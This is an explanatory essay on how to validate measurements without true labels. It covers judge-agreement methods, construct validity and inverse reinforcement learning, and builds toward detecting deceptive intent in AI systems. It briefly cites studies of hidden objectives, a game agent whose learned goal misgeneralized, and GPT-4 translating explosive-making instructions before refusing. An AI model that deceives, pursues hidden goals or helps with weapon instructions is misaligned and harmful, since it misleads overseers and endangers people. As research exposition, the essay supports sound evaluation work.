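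*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) used calculations like this one to create training labels quickly from several unreliable sources. The general idea appeared much earlier in Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which estimates the error rates of observers who record information about patients when the true answers aren't available. Their method allows more than two answers and lets an observer be better at recognising some answers than others. It starts with a guess at each patient's true state, such as the majority opinion. It then estimates each observer's error rates as if the guesses were correct, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

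Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why estimating error rates without true labels usually takes at least three observers. If each observer answers yes or no, the unknowns are two error rates per observer and the share of people who have the condition.

| Observers | Unknown quantities | Independent frequencies in the data |
|---|---|---|
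| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

In one of Walter and Irwig's examples, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three saw thickening of the membrane around the lungs in 34 men, and none of them saw it in 1,513. The method estimated that about 5% of the men had it and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points. The second radiologist's higher miss rate could reflect less skill, but Walter and Irwig note that this radiologist may just have used different criteria, or that the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other. With three observers, the method has to estimate seven unknowns from seven frequencies, which leaves no data for checking whether the errors were independent.

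Two tests can be enough to estimate error rates without labels if they are used on two populations. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assumed that a test has the same error rates in both populations but that the disease is more common in one. This leaves six unknowns, with six observed frequencies to estimate them from. They tried the method on two tuberculosis skin tests, Mantoux and Tine, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%.

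Estimates from agreement alone came close to estimates from known cases, which is encouraging. But the 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and because they all had tuberculosis, their results could confirm only how often the tests missed the disease. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But Mantoux and Tine both detect a skin reaction to tuberculin, and someone who carries the infection without being ill can react to both. The concept behind the estimates may therefore have been "reacts to tuberculin" rather than "has tuberculosis".

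### When judges share a proxy

The same thing can happen to the judges of lying. Suppose all three really detect the speaker's nervousness, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 80% and independent errors. They will agree 74%, 74% and 68% of the time, as before, and the calculation will give the same three accuracies.

These accuracies are now how often each judge is right about nervousness. If nervousness matches lying in 70% of the recordings, independently of the judges' errors, then A is right about lying 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, of the time, and B and C are right 62% of the time. If it matches in only half of them, all three judges do no better than chance at detecting lies. More recordings wouldn't help, because the calculation uses only the verdicts and would be the same if the judges were looking for nervous speakers.

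The method also goes wrong if only some of the judges share their errors. Suppose C stops watching and copies B. B and C now agree every time, so their correlation is 1, while each still has a correlation of 0.48 with A. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C, and 74% for A, who is still the best judge.

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) studied errors of this kind in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*. With labelled examples, estimates of each source's accuracy improve as the number of examples grows, even if the sources share errors, but without labels a bias remains however many examples there are. As a partial remedy, they estimated each source's accuracy from every possible pair of other sources and took the median. They tested the resulting labels on real data using F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both false alarms and misses. Without labels,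 the method scored 64.8, or 68.1 with the median, while the same amount of labelled data gave 71.8. The median helps when most pairs of sources are independent, so it wouldn't help with judges who all follow nervousness.

With four or more judges, some frequencies are left over after fitting the model, and statisticians use them to look for shared errors. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tested how well this works. They simulated 504,000 sets of results from four medical tests, in which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and fitted a model that assumed independence. One common tool plots how far the correlation between each pair of tests differs from what the model predicts. It detected a problem somewhere in 74.3% of cases, but it flagged tests 1 and 2 in 12.1% and wrongly flagged tests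 3 and 4 in 64.9%.

A likely reason is that the model treats whatever tests 1 and 2 have in common as the disease. It then underestimates the accuracy of tests 3 and 4, which agree with each other more than it predicts. This also fits the finding that the tool worked better when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two.

Researchers can instead add the shared errors to the model, but *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) points out that this adds unknowns and can leave too little information to determine a single answer. Researchers also need to know something about how the tests work to decide which errors to allow for. Even so, simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* supported earlier findings that wrongly assuming independence is much better than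 treating one imperfect test as the truth. The same caution would apply to AI designers who treat a single annotator's guesses about intent as correct.

### Language models as judges

Researchers now often use one language model to judge another's answers, and they may have no labels to show how accurate the judge is. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the share of answers that the judge marks as correct is generally a biased estimate of the true share. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The judge will accept 27% + 14% = 41% of all answers. Someone who knew the judge's error rates could recover the true figure, since (0.41 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30. Those rates have to come from labels or from agreement between judges.

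*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two language models that classified code comments. Two models alone provide too little information for the method, so the study started the procedure from 400 human labels and built in the assumption that the models are usually right.

Language models used as judges may be especially likely to share errors. *CARE* (2026) describes a method that tries to separate an answer's quality from other factors that affect several judges at once, such as its length and style. This should help when those factors differ from quality in a recognisable way. But someone still has to decide which of the hidden factors is quality, and if all the judges rate longer answers higher, the factor that best explains their agreement may be length.

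A small number of labels can help a great deal. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) considers a panel of many imperfect judges, with only enough labels for a small sample. It finds that using the labels to correct the whole panel's confidence usually works better than using them to keep only the judges that seem most accurate.

Some checks need no labels and no assumption of independence. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree can't both be completely right. Suppose one judge marks nine of ten answers correct and another marks four correct. They must disagree on at least five answers, and one of them is wrong each time. Together they have made at least five errors, so one judge has made at least three and is at most 70% accurate. If we require every judge to be at least 80% accurate, we know that at least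 one of them has failed, but not which.

Corrada-Emmanuel's method lists every combination of accuracies that could have produced the judges' totals, and raises an alarm if none of them meets the requirement. It can't raise a false alarm, because the conclusion follows by arithmetic. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applied the method to graders who compared 25 pairs of language-model answers and could choose the first answer, the second or a tie. Their disagreements alone showed that two graders couldn't both have been more than 46% accurate on all three kinds of case.

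These alarms have the opposite weakness to the earlier calculation. They never flag a good panel, but they can't detect when judges agree on a wrong answer. Measures of uncertainty can have this problem too. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes vote entropy, which is highest when a panel splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous, whether the panel is right or wrong.

### A network of predictions

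Psychologists cannot look up how anxious or intelligent someone is, so they have had to check their tests in other ways. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an influential approach in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Researchers would write down a theory of how the attribute relates to other attributes and to observable things, then check whether the test scores follow the predicted pattern. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of relations in the theory a nomological network.

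The theory behind a measure of lying might predict that scores rise when people have something to gain from a lie, that high scores go with later contradictions, and that scores don't rise when an honest person is frightened. Testing the last prediction would expose judges who respond to nervousness rather than to lying. A failed prediction doesn't show by itself that the measure is bad, because the theory may be wrong or the experiment flawed. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the measure if rival explanations, such as nervousness, predict something different.

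Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more systematic check in 1959. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In this invented example, some judges watch videos and others read transcripts, and both groups rate lying and nervousness. Each number in brackets is a reliability, the correlation between a measure and a repeat of itself.

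| | Lying, video | Nervousness, video | Lying, transcript | Nervousness, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, video | (0.88) | | | |
| Nervousness, video | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Lying, transcript | 0.55 | 0.52 | (0.85) | |
| Nervousness, transcript | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | (0.86) |

The two measures of lying have a correlation of 0.55, which is some evidence of what Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity, or agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. They also wanted discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits should not agree too much. But the ratings of lying from videos correlate more strongly with ratings of nervousness from the same videos (0.75) than with the other measure of lying. Even when both the trait and the method differ, the correlations are 0.52 and 0.50, almost as high as 0.55. The judges may therefore be rating much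 the same thing when they rate lying and nervousness.

Some correlation between the traits is natural, because lying does make some people nervous. But if the measures worked well, we might expect 0.75 and 0.70 to fall to about 0.3, and 0.52 and 0.50 to fall further, while 0.55 stayed the same. The calculation from three judges couldn't have revealed the problem, since it uses only ratings of lying. The matrix can reveal it only because someone thought to measure nervousness too.

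### Does the attribute cause the score?

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden objected to this whole approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because changes in temperature make its liquid expand or contract, and defining this relationship doesn't require a network of correlations. They concluded that researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores.

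The example of cats and sofas supports part of this objection, since a network based only on correlations can't distinguish two things that always appear together. A defender of Cronbach and Meehl could reply that their networks can include predictions about experiments, and an experiment that changes the attribute is evidence about causes.

The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to apply to intent. Someone who believes that intentions are internal states can accept the requirement and look for those states. On Dennett's view, there may be no separate thing that causes the behaviour, so he would probably need a different definition of validity.

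Fitting a model of a latent variable doesn't establish the causal claim either. A factor model assumes that each observed score is

X_i = λ_i·η + ε_i,

where η is the latent factor, λ_i is how strongly score i depends on it, and ε_i is noise. Researchers often estimate η and then describe it as a cause of something else. Imai (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, explains that the same model fits whether the factor is a real cause or only a statistical summary of the scores. He was discussing work by Tyler VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt, who derived a statistical test of the causal reading.

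The equation suggests how such a test can work. Suppose λ is 1 for one score and 0.5 for another. If a treatment affects the scores only through η and raises the first by 2 points, it should raise the second by 1. If the second doesn't change, the treatment isn't working through η alone. The right ratio would be evidence for the causal reading but not proof, because a proxy could produce it too. Researchers have an advantage with AI systems because they can change a model's internal state directly, or train a model to have a hidden objective, and then see whether the score changes.

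### Validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers have begun to use these ideas. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who trace many misleading claims about the fairness of algorithms to a gap between the concept and its measurement. A court may want to know the risk that someone will commit another crime, but the data might record only whether the police arrested that person again. Two people who behave the same way can then get different labels if the police patrol one person's neighbourhood more than the other's. Jacobs and Wallach suggest writing down the assumed connection between the concept and its measurement as a latent variable model, which lets other people examine the assumption but doesn't make it true.

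Wallach and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to systems that generate text and images, in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They separate four levels that evaluators often run together. For deception, these might be:

- Background concept: everything that people mean by "deception".
- Systematised concept: a definition that evaluators can work with, such as "tries to make the user believe something that the system represents as false".
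- Measurement instrument: a set of prompts, and a language model that grades the replies.
- Measurement: a result, such as "deceptive in 7% of replies".

People who dispute the 7% may disagree about any of these. One critic might think the definition should include misleading silence, while another might accept the definition but doubt that the grader can tell a lie from a mistake. Better grading would answer only the second critic. The definition also depends on what the system represents as false, so evaluators who use it need evidence about the system's internals as well as its replies.

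*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examined how far existing benchmarks meet such standards. Twenty-nine reviewers assessed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found problems with how the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, which tasks they used and how they scored the results. Only about 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Adding these is fairly easy, but a statistical test can show only that one model's lead is unlikely to be luck. If models score higher on a "reasoning" benchmark because they have seen similar puzzles before, a model that has seen more of them can have a statistically significant lead without reasoning any better.

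## Can a person's intent be recovered from behaviour?

Before anyone can check a claim about a person's intent, they need to say what they mean by it. Four terms are easy to confuse:

- A preference ranks outcomes. For example, someone may prefer tea to coffee.
- A reward function puts numbers on preferences by scoring each action in each situation.
- A goal is an outcome that someone is trying to bring about, such as having a mug of tea.
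- An intention connects a goal to an action. It is what the person does the action for.

Someone can prefer sunshine to rain without having sunshine as a goal, because they can't change the weather. They may also want tea but be filling the kettle for a neighbour's hot-water bottle.

### Intention as a reason for acting

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome when they wouldn't have acted if the action had made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn a similar idea into a test. Suppose another action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If that guarantee would make the other action just as good for the agent, the outcome was the agent's reason for acting.

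For example, a person leaves a guest in the living room and goes to make tea. The person gets tea and a break from the guest, and the kitchen window steams up. Three people might make this trip for different reasons. Each of them loses 2 points for the effort, and none of them cares about the window.

| | Value of tea | Value of a break | Going to the kitchen | Staying, if a friend brings tea | Staying, if the guest steps outside | Staying, if both happen |
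|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bored | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Thirsty and bored | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If a friend brought tea, the thirsty person would stay, so they intended to get tea, but the bored person would still go, so tea wasn't their reason for going.

The third person's intent is harder to identify, because neither change alone would keep them in the living room. The simple test would imply that they intended neither outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with a bomber who wants two people dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if all of them were brought about some other way, and they count everything in that set as intended. For the third person, the set is tea and a break. It doesn't include the steam on the window, because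 steaming up the window some other way wouldn't change anyone's decision.

The answer also depends on the alternatives to the action. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but he intends only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is a second job that pays the same and pleases his parents.

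What an agent counts as intending also depends on the model's variables. Suppose an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one person and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends the collision but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. The definition therefore can't determine the right level of abstraction, because someone has to choose a level before applying it.

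Ward and colleagues found that the earlier definition wrongly lets agents intend outcomes they can't influence. They imagine a program that chooses videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best result for the program, although it can't make this happen. The earlier definition counts continued watching as intended only if the user falls asleep, whereas theirs counts it as intended only if the program's choice of video affects whether the user keeps watching.

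Both papers make intention depend on beliefs. For example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

### Testing intent by changing the situation

Observers can't see anyone's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is guaranteed in advance. To test whether the person in the living room wants tea, we could bring them a mug of tea and see whether they still go to the kitchen.

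They applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

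Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this change in advice means that GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

In another case the definition gave a strange result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but the extra sentence more likely drew attention to what the text was about. The researchers had meant to hold one outcome fixed, but they had also changed the model's information.

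Ward and colleagues proved that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities under two conditions. The agent must choose the best policy after every possible change to its situation, and it must switch policies only when it gains by doing so. People often don't meet these conditions. Someone who makes tea every afternoon might walk to the kitchen even while holding a full mug, and the test would then wrongly indicate that they hadn't wanted tea.

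### Inferring rewards from actions

In reinforcement learning, a program gets a reward function and learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from a policy. In an online essay, Steinhardt and Evans explain that this is appealing because any record of human behaviour is potential training data, and nobody has to label it.

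Even if a person is perfectly rational, many reward functions fit what they do. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does a less obvious change called potential shaping. If s is the situation before an action and s′ the situation after it, the new reward is

R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces a reward's value with each step of delay, and Φ is a function that can assign any number to each situation. Suppose γ is 0.5, and Φ is 40 when the kettle is on and 0 otherwise.

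| | Tea reward (R₁) | Kettle reward (R₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the kettle on | 0 | 20 |
| Making tea, one step later | 10 | −30 |
| Total if γ = 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total if γ = 0.9 | 9 | −7 |

Under the first reward, the person likes tea, while under the second they like switching the kettle on and dislike making tea. The second reward also subtracts 20 for each step the kettle is left on and 40 for switching it off again, so with γ = 0.5, switching it on without making tea is no better than doing nothing. Making tea is the best plan under both rewards, so no amount of footage of this person would show which reward they have.

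More varied evidence can help. A person with γ = 0.9 would make tea under the tea reward but do nothing under the kettle reward. So if we could watch two people with the same reward but different discount factors, we could tell which reward it was. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a similar general result for agents who add a particular kind of randomness to otherwise rational choices. Observing how such agents act on the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

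Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner who can change the effects of actions at will can recover an agent's reward as fully as is theoretically possible in a small number of experiments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for when data from several agents are enough to identify the reward. It also shows that such data can sometimes be enough for planning in a new environment even when the reward is still ambiguous.

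These results assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions. People forget things, put off work and misjudge risks, so an observer would have to infer both how they plan and what they want.

### Opposite rewards, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the part of a person that turns rewards into behaviour a planner. If p is the planner, R the reward and π the policy, then

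p(R) = π.

Observers see only π. They can choose any R they like and find a planner that makes the equation true.

Suppose that a person makes tea on 90% of mornings. Let r be how much more reward they get from making tea than from not making it. With an added number β, the choice model from the drinks example becomes

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βr)).

A positive β means that they tend to choose what they want, and a negative β means that they tend to choose the opposite.

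| Planner | r | P(tea) | Log-likelihood of 90 teas in 100 new mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rational, β = 1 | 2.2 | 90% | −32.5 |
| Mostly anti-rational, β = −1 | −2.2 | 90% | −32.5 |
| Fixed habit that ignores rewards | 0 | 90% | −32.5 |

The held-out scores are identical and would remain so no matter how many mornings the test included. But an assistant trying to help this person would put the kettle on in the first case, hide it in the second, and have no reason to do either in the third.

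Moving the mugs or changing the weather doesn't help to recover the person's intent, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour the same in every situation. The "habit" can be a complete list of what the person would do in any circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows this whole policy, so further observation adds no information. The test of bringing someone tea is just another situation on that list. Ward and colleagues can interpret the test's result because they assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

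The possible harm is large. Whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function fits the person's behaviour but makes the assistant fall short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Explaining tea drinking by saying the drinker is anti-rational seems absurd, and scientists often reject absurd explanations because they are needlessly complicated. To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

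Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The habit explanation needs little more than that, because it stores the behaviour and adds a reward of zero. Another short explanation stores the behaviour and gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does next. This implies that people never make mistakes, so someone who burns their toast must have wanted it burnt.

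A sensible explanation has to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make. For example, it must specify how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. If this takes 5,000 extra bits and the habit explanation takes 100, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit makes the habit explanation 2^4,900 times as probable.

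Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the unwanted explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the sensible one is much more complicated. Their evidence is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person, so these judgements can't follow from behaviour alone. A critic could reply that the shortest program for predicting people may itself compute what they want, in which case the sensible explanation might be about as short as the others. But the habit explanation would still need only a few more lines to run that program, store its output as a habit and set the reward to zero.

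Simplicity helps even less in ruling out the reversed explanation, which changes only two signs. Reversing it again gives back the original, so either one may be shorter, depending on the programming language.

To choose between the explanations, observers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or claims about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In the tea example, it would be enough to assume that people usually choose what they want, which rules out the reversed explanation, and that they seldom act for no reason, which rules out the empty habit. The calculation about the three judges of lying relied on a similar assumption, that the judges did better than chance. These assumptions are plausible, but observers could not have obtained them from any held-out score.

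### Small mistakes about how people act

Most researchers assume that people are roughly rational, and then have to ask how much harm it does if this assumption is slightly wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe several ordinary ways it can be wrong.

A model can infer the wrong intent if it misjudges what someone knows. If a person walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew this will infer that they wanted a walk. A model can also go wrong by leaving out a common weakness. In a simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and finishes on the last. After six days, a model that assumed she was rational apart from random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A model that allowed for people giving too much weight to immediate costs never became confident of this.

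Long-term plans make validation in particular difficult. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but if it makes two small mistakes about how the plan works, it scores 98%, less than the wrong model.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal would also predict the details better, such as which parts of the task the person does most carefully. They think the objection is reasonable but not certain to be right. Language models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted better than models that used grammatical trees, although linguists had once expected the opposite.

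Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied such errors mathematically. Let g be the way a person really turns rewards into behaviour and f the way that the observer assumes. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees g(R*) and infers some reward R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R*).

Apart from some technical conditions, f is robust to the error if R′ is always equivalent to R*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

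The simplest standard model assumes that people always act optimally, and it isn't robust to any error in either sense. A second model, called Boltzmann rationality, makes an action more likely the better it is:

P(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward that the person can expect after taking action a in situation s. This model still finds the right best policies if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. But for the full ranking, it is robust only to a wrong value of β. A third standard model, which assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, is robust for the full ranking only to a wrong value for the size of the bonus.

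For example, suppose someone values tea at 10, coffee at 9 and water at 0. They choose tea 90% of the time and otherwise pick coffee or water at random, 5% each. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will infer that coffee and water are equally good and that tea is better than both by ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The observer correctly identifies the favourite, but if the tea runs out, an assistant relying on the inferred reward might bring the person water, even though they like coffee almost as much as tea.

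None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions change the world. In the kettle example, if an observer assumes that γ is 0.5, the tea reward and the kettle reward fit equally well. If γ is really 0.9 and the observer has settled on the kettle reward, an assistant that plans with the person's real discount factor will conclude that tea isn't worth making. Skalse and Abate found that restricting the possible rewards in advance doesn't change such results much.

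Their first analysis treated rewards as either equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the distance between rewards and concluded that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### A more hopeful result

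Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. But this happens only if the person departs from the assumed model at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, which is unlikely in practice.

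For more natural errors, they proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and c measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. If D is 0.01 and c is 2, the average squared error is at most 0.01, so the reward is typically off by no more than 0.1. If c is 0.02 instead, the limit on the typical error rises to 1. A better model of the person lowers the limit in both cases.

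Hong and colleagues then simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning a task. In simple maze-like worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, when assumptions about a person's behaviour were only slightly wrong, the inferred reward was also only slightly wrong.

They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the imitator as the true human policy and gradually changed the assumed policy from a near-optimal player's to the imitator's. As the assumed policy approached the imitator's, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate, with no sign of sudden large errors.

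The researchers had set the task in this experiment, so they knew the right answer and could measure the error, which they couldn't do with ordinary footage of people. Giving people a goal is a good way to get labels for intent, but the intent of someone told to land a spacecraft may be easier to infer than that of someone with mixed or hidden motives. The unknown reward was also a single number, the position of the landing pad.

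### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from several assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which excludes cases like the tea and kettle rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues call it "rather strong", but they made it to study errors about the person separately from ambiguity about the reward.

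They also assume that behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem where this natural-sounding assumption fails, and Skalse and Abate complain that nobody has shown how often it holds.

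The two groups also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between the numbers that define the rewards. This difference is very small for rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for making tea, which lead to opposite actions, and large for rewards of 1 and 100, which lead to the same action.

Finally, a limit that shrinks in proportion to the error can still be too loose to use. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

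2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)),

where γ and γ′ are the assumed and real discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, D could be as high as about 9, which allows for very different behaviour. Their simulated errors were much smaller than such limits allow, so the experiments are more encouraging than the theorem.

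Both sides agree that the observer needs a good model of how people act. Hong and colleagues show that improving this model is worthwhile under certain conditions. An observer can't use their theorem to check whether the current model is good enough, because c, D and the true reward are all unknown for a person going about their day.

### Human judgement as a substitute for labels

People infer each other's intentions all the time, and they often agree about what someone intends. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must therefore share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Researchers could try to learn these assumptions by building a model that attributes goals as people do.

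The main approach is Bayesian inverse planning. As *AutoToM* (2025) explains, the framework goes back to work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum in 2009. It describes how an observer might infer goals and beliefs by assuming that the agent acts rationally and then reasoning backwards from the actions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a typical version. An agent with goal g and belief b chooses action a with probability

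P(a | b, g) ∝ e^(−βC),

where C is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching g after taking a. The observer then combines this with how likely each goal was beforehand.

Suppose a person in the kitchen is heading for either the mugs on the left or the biscuits on the right, and both are equally likely at first. After a step to the left, the mugs are 2 steps away and the biscuits 4. After a step to the right, the distances are reversed. With β = 1, someone who wants a mug steps left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, and someone who wants biscuits steps left with probability 12%. One step to the left therefore raises the probability that the person wants a mug from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to about 98%.

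The same calculation can cover beliefs. If the model allows that a person may not know the café has closed, their walk to its door is good evidence that they want a drink. According to *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), this is the main difference from inverse reinforcement learning, which generally can't recover such features of a person's thinking from rewards alone. Someone still has to decide which beliefs and limitations to include, though *AutoToM* describes a system that proposes a model of the agent for each question and adjusts it automatically.

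*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) compared a model called GenEA with the judgements of sixty people. They watched an agent act on coloured blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it intended to make. In other trials, they inferred the agent's actions. GenEA's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.88, accounting for about 77% of the variation in their answers. It did significantly better than the alternatives, including simpler rules of thumb. The study covered only 17 different situations, because the remaining trials repeated them in other colours.

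This is good evidence that the model attributes goals as people do, at least with blocks. But, as with an annotator's labels, agreement doesn't show that the attributions are true. If an actor fills a kettle in ten scenes only because the director asked, viewers and the model might both put the probability of "wants tea" at 90% each time. They would agree perfectly and be wrong in all ten scenes.

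### Could human judgement be the truth about intent?

Whether a comment is "toxic" plausibly depends only on people's considered judgement. One could say the same about intent. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and reward "reasonable" if they fit human judgements about rationality, without appealing to any further fact in the person's head. Dennett takes a similar view of belief, which he defines in terms of the best interpretation of behaviour. If this is right, human judgements are the missing labels, and a high score on held-out judgements would validate a model of intent in the ordinary way.

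The actor example shows that this can't be true of every judgement, since the viewers were wrong and would admit it if they saw the script. The view is more plausible if the judges know far more, including what the person did before and afterwards and how they responded when someone brought them tea. Researchers seldom have such well-informed judgements.

Well-informed judges may also disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. If judgement is the standard, there may be no single right answer in such cases, and a model's score would depend on whom the researchers asked and when.

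Realists and followers of Dennett could agree about the actor, because more evidence would correct the viewers. They would disagree about the anti-rational tea drinker, whose behaviour fits the ordinary explanation equally well in every situation. A realist would ask which explanation matches what happens in the person's brain. Someone who takes informed human judgement as the standard would say that the person wants tea, because no sensible judge would say otherwise.

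## Can a detector of deceptive intent in AI systems be validated?

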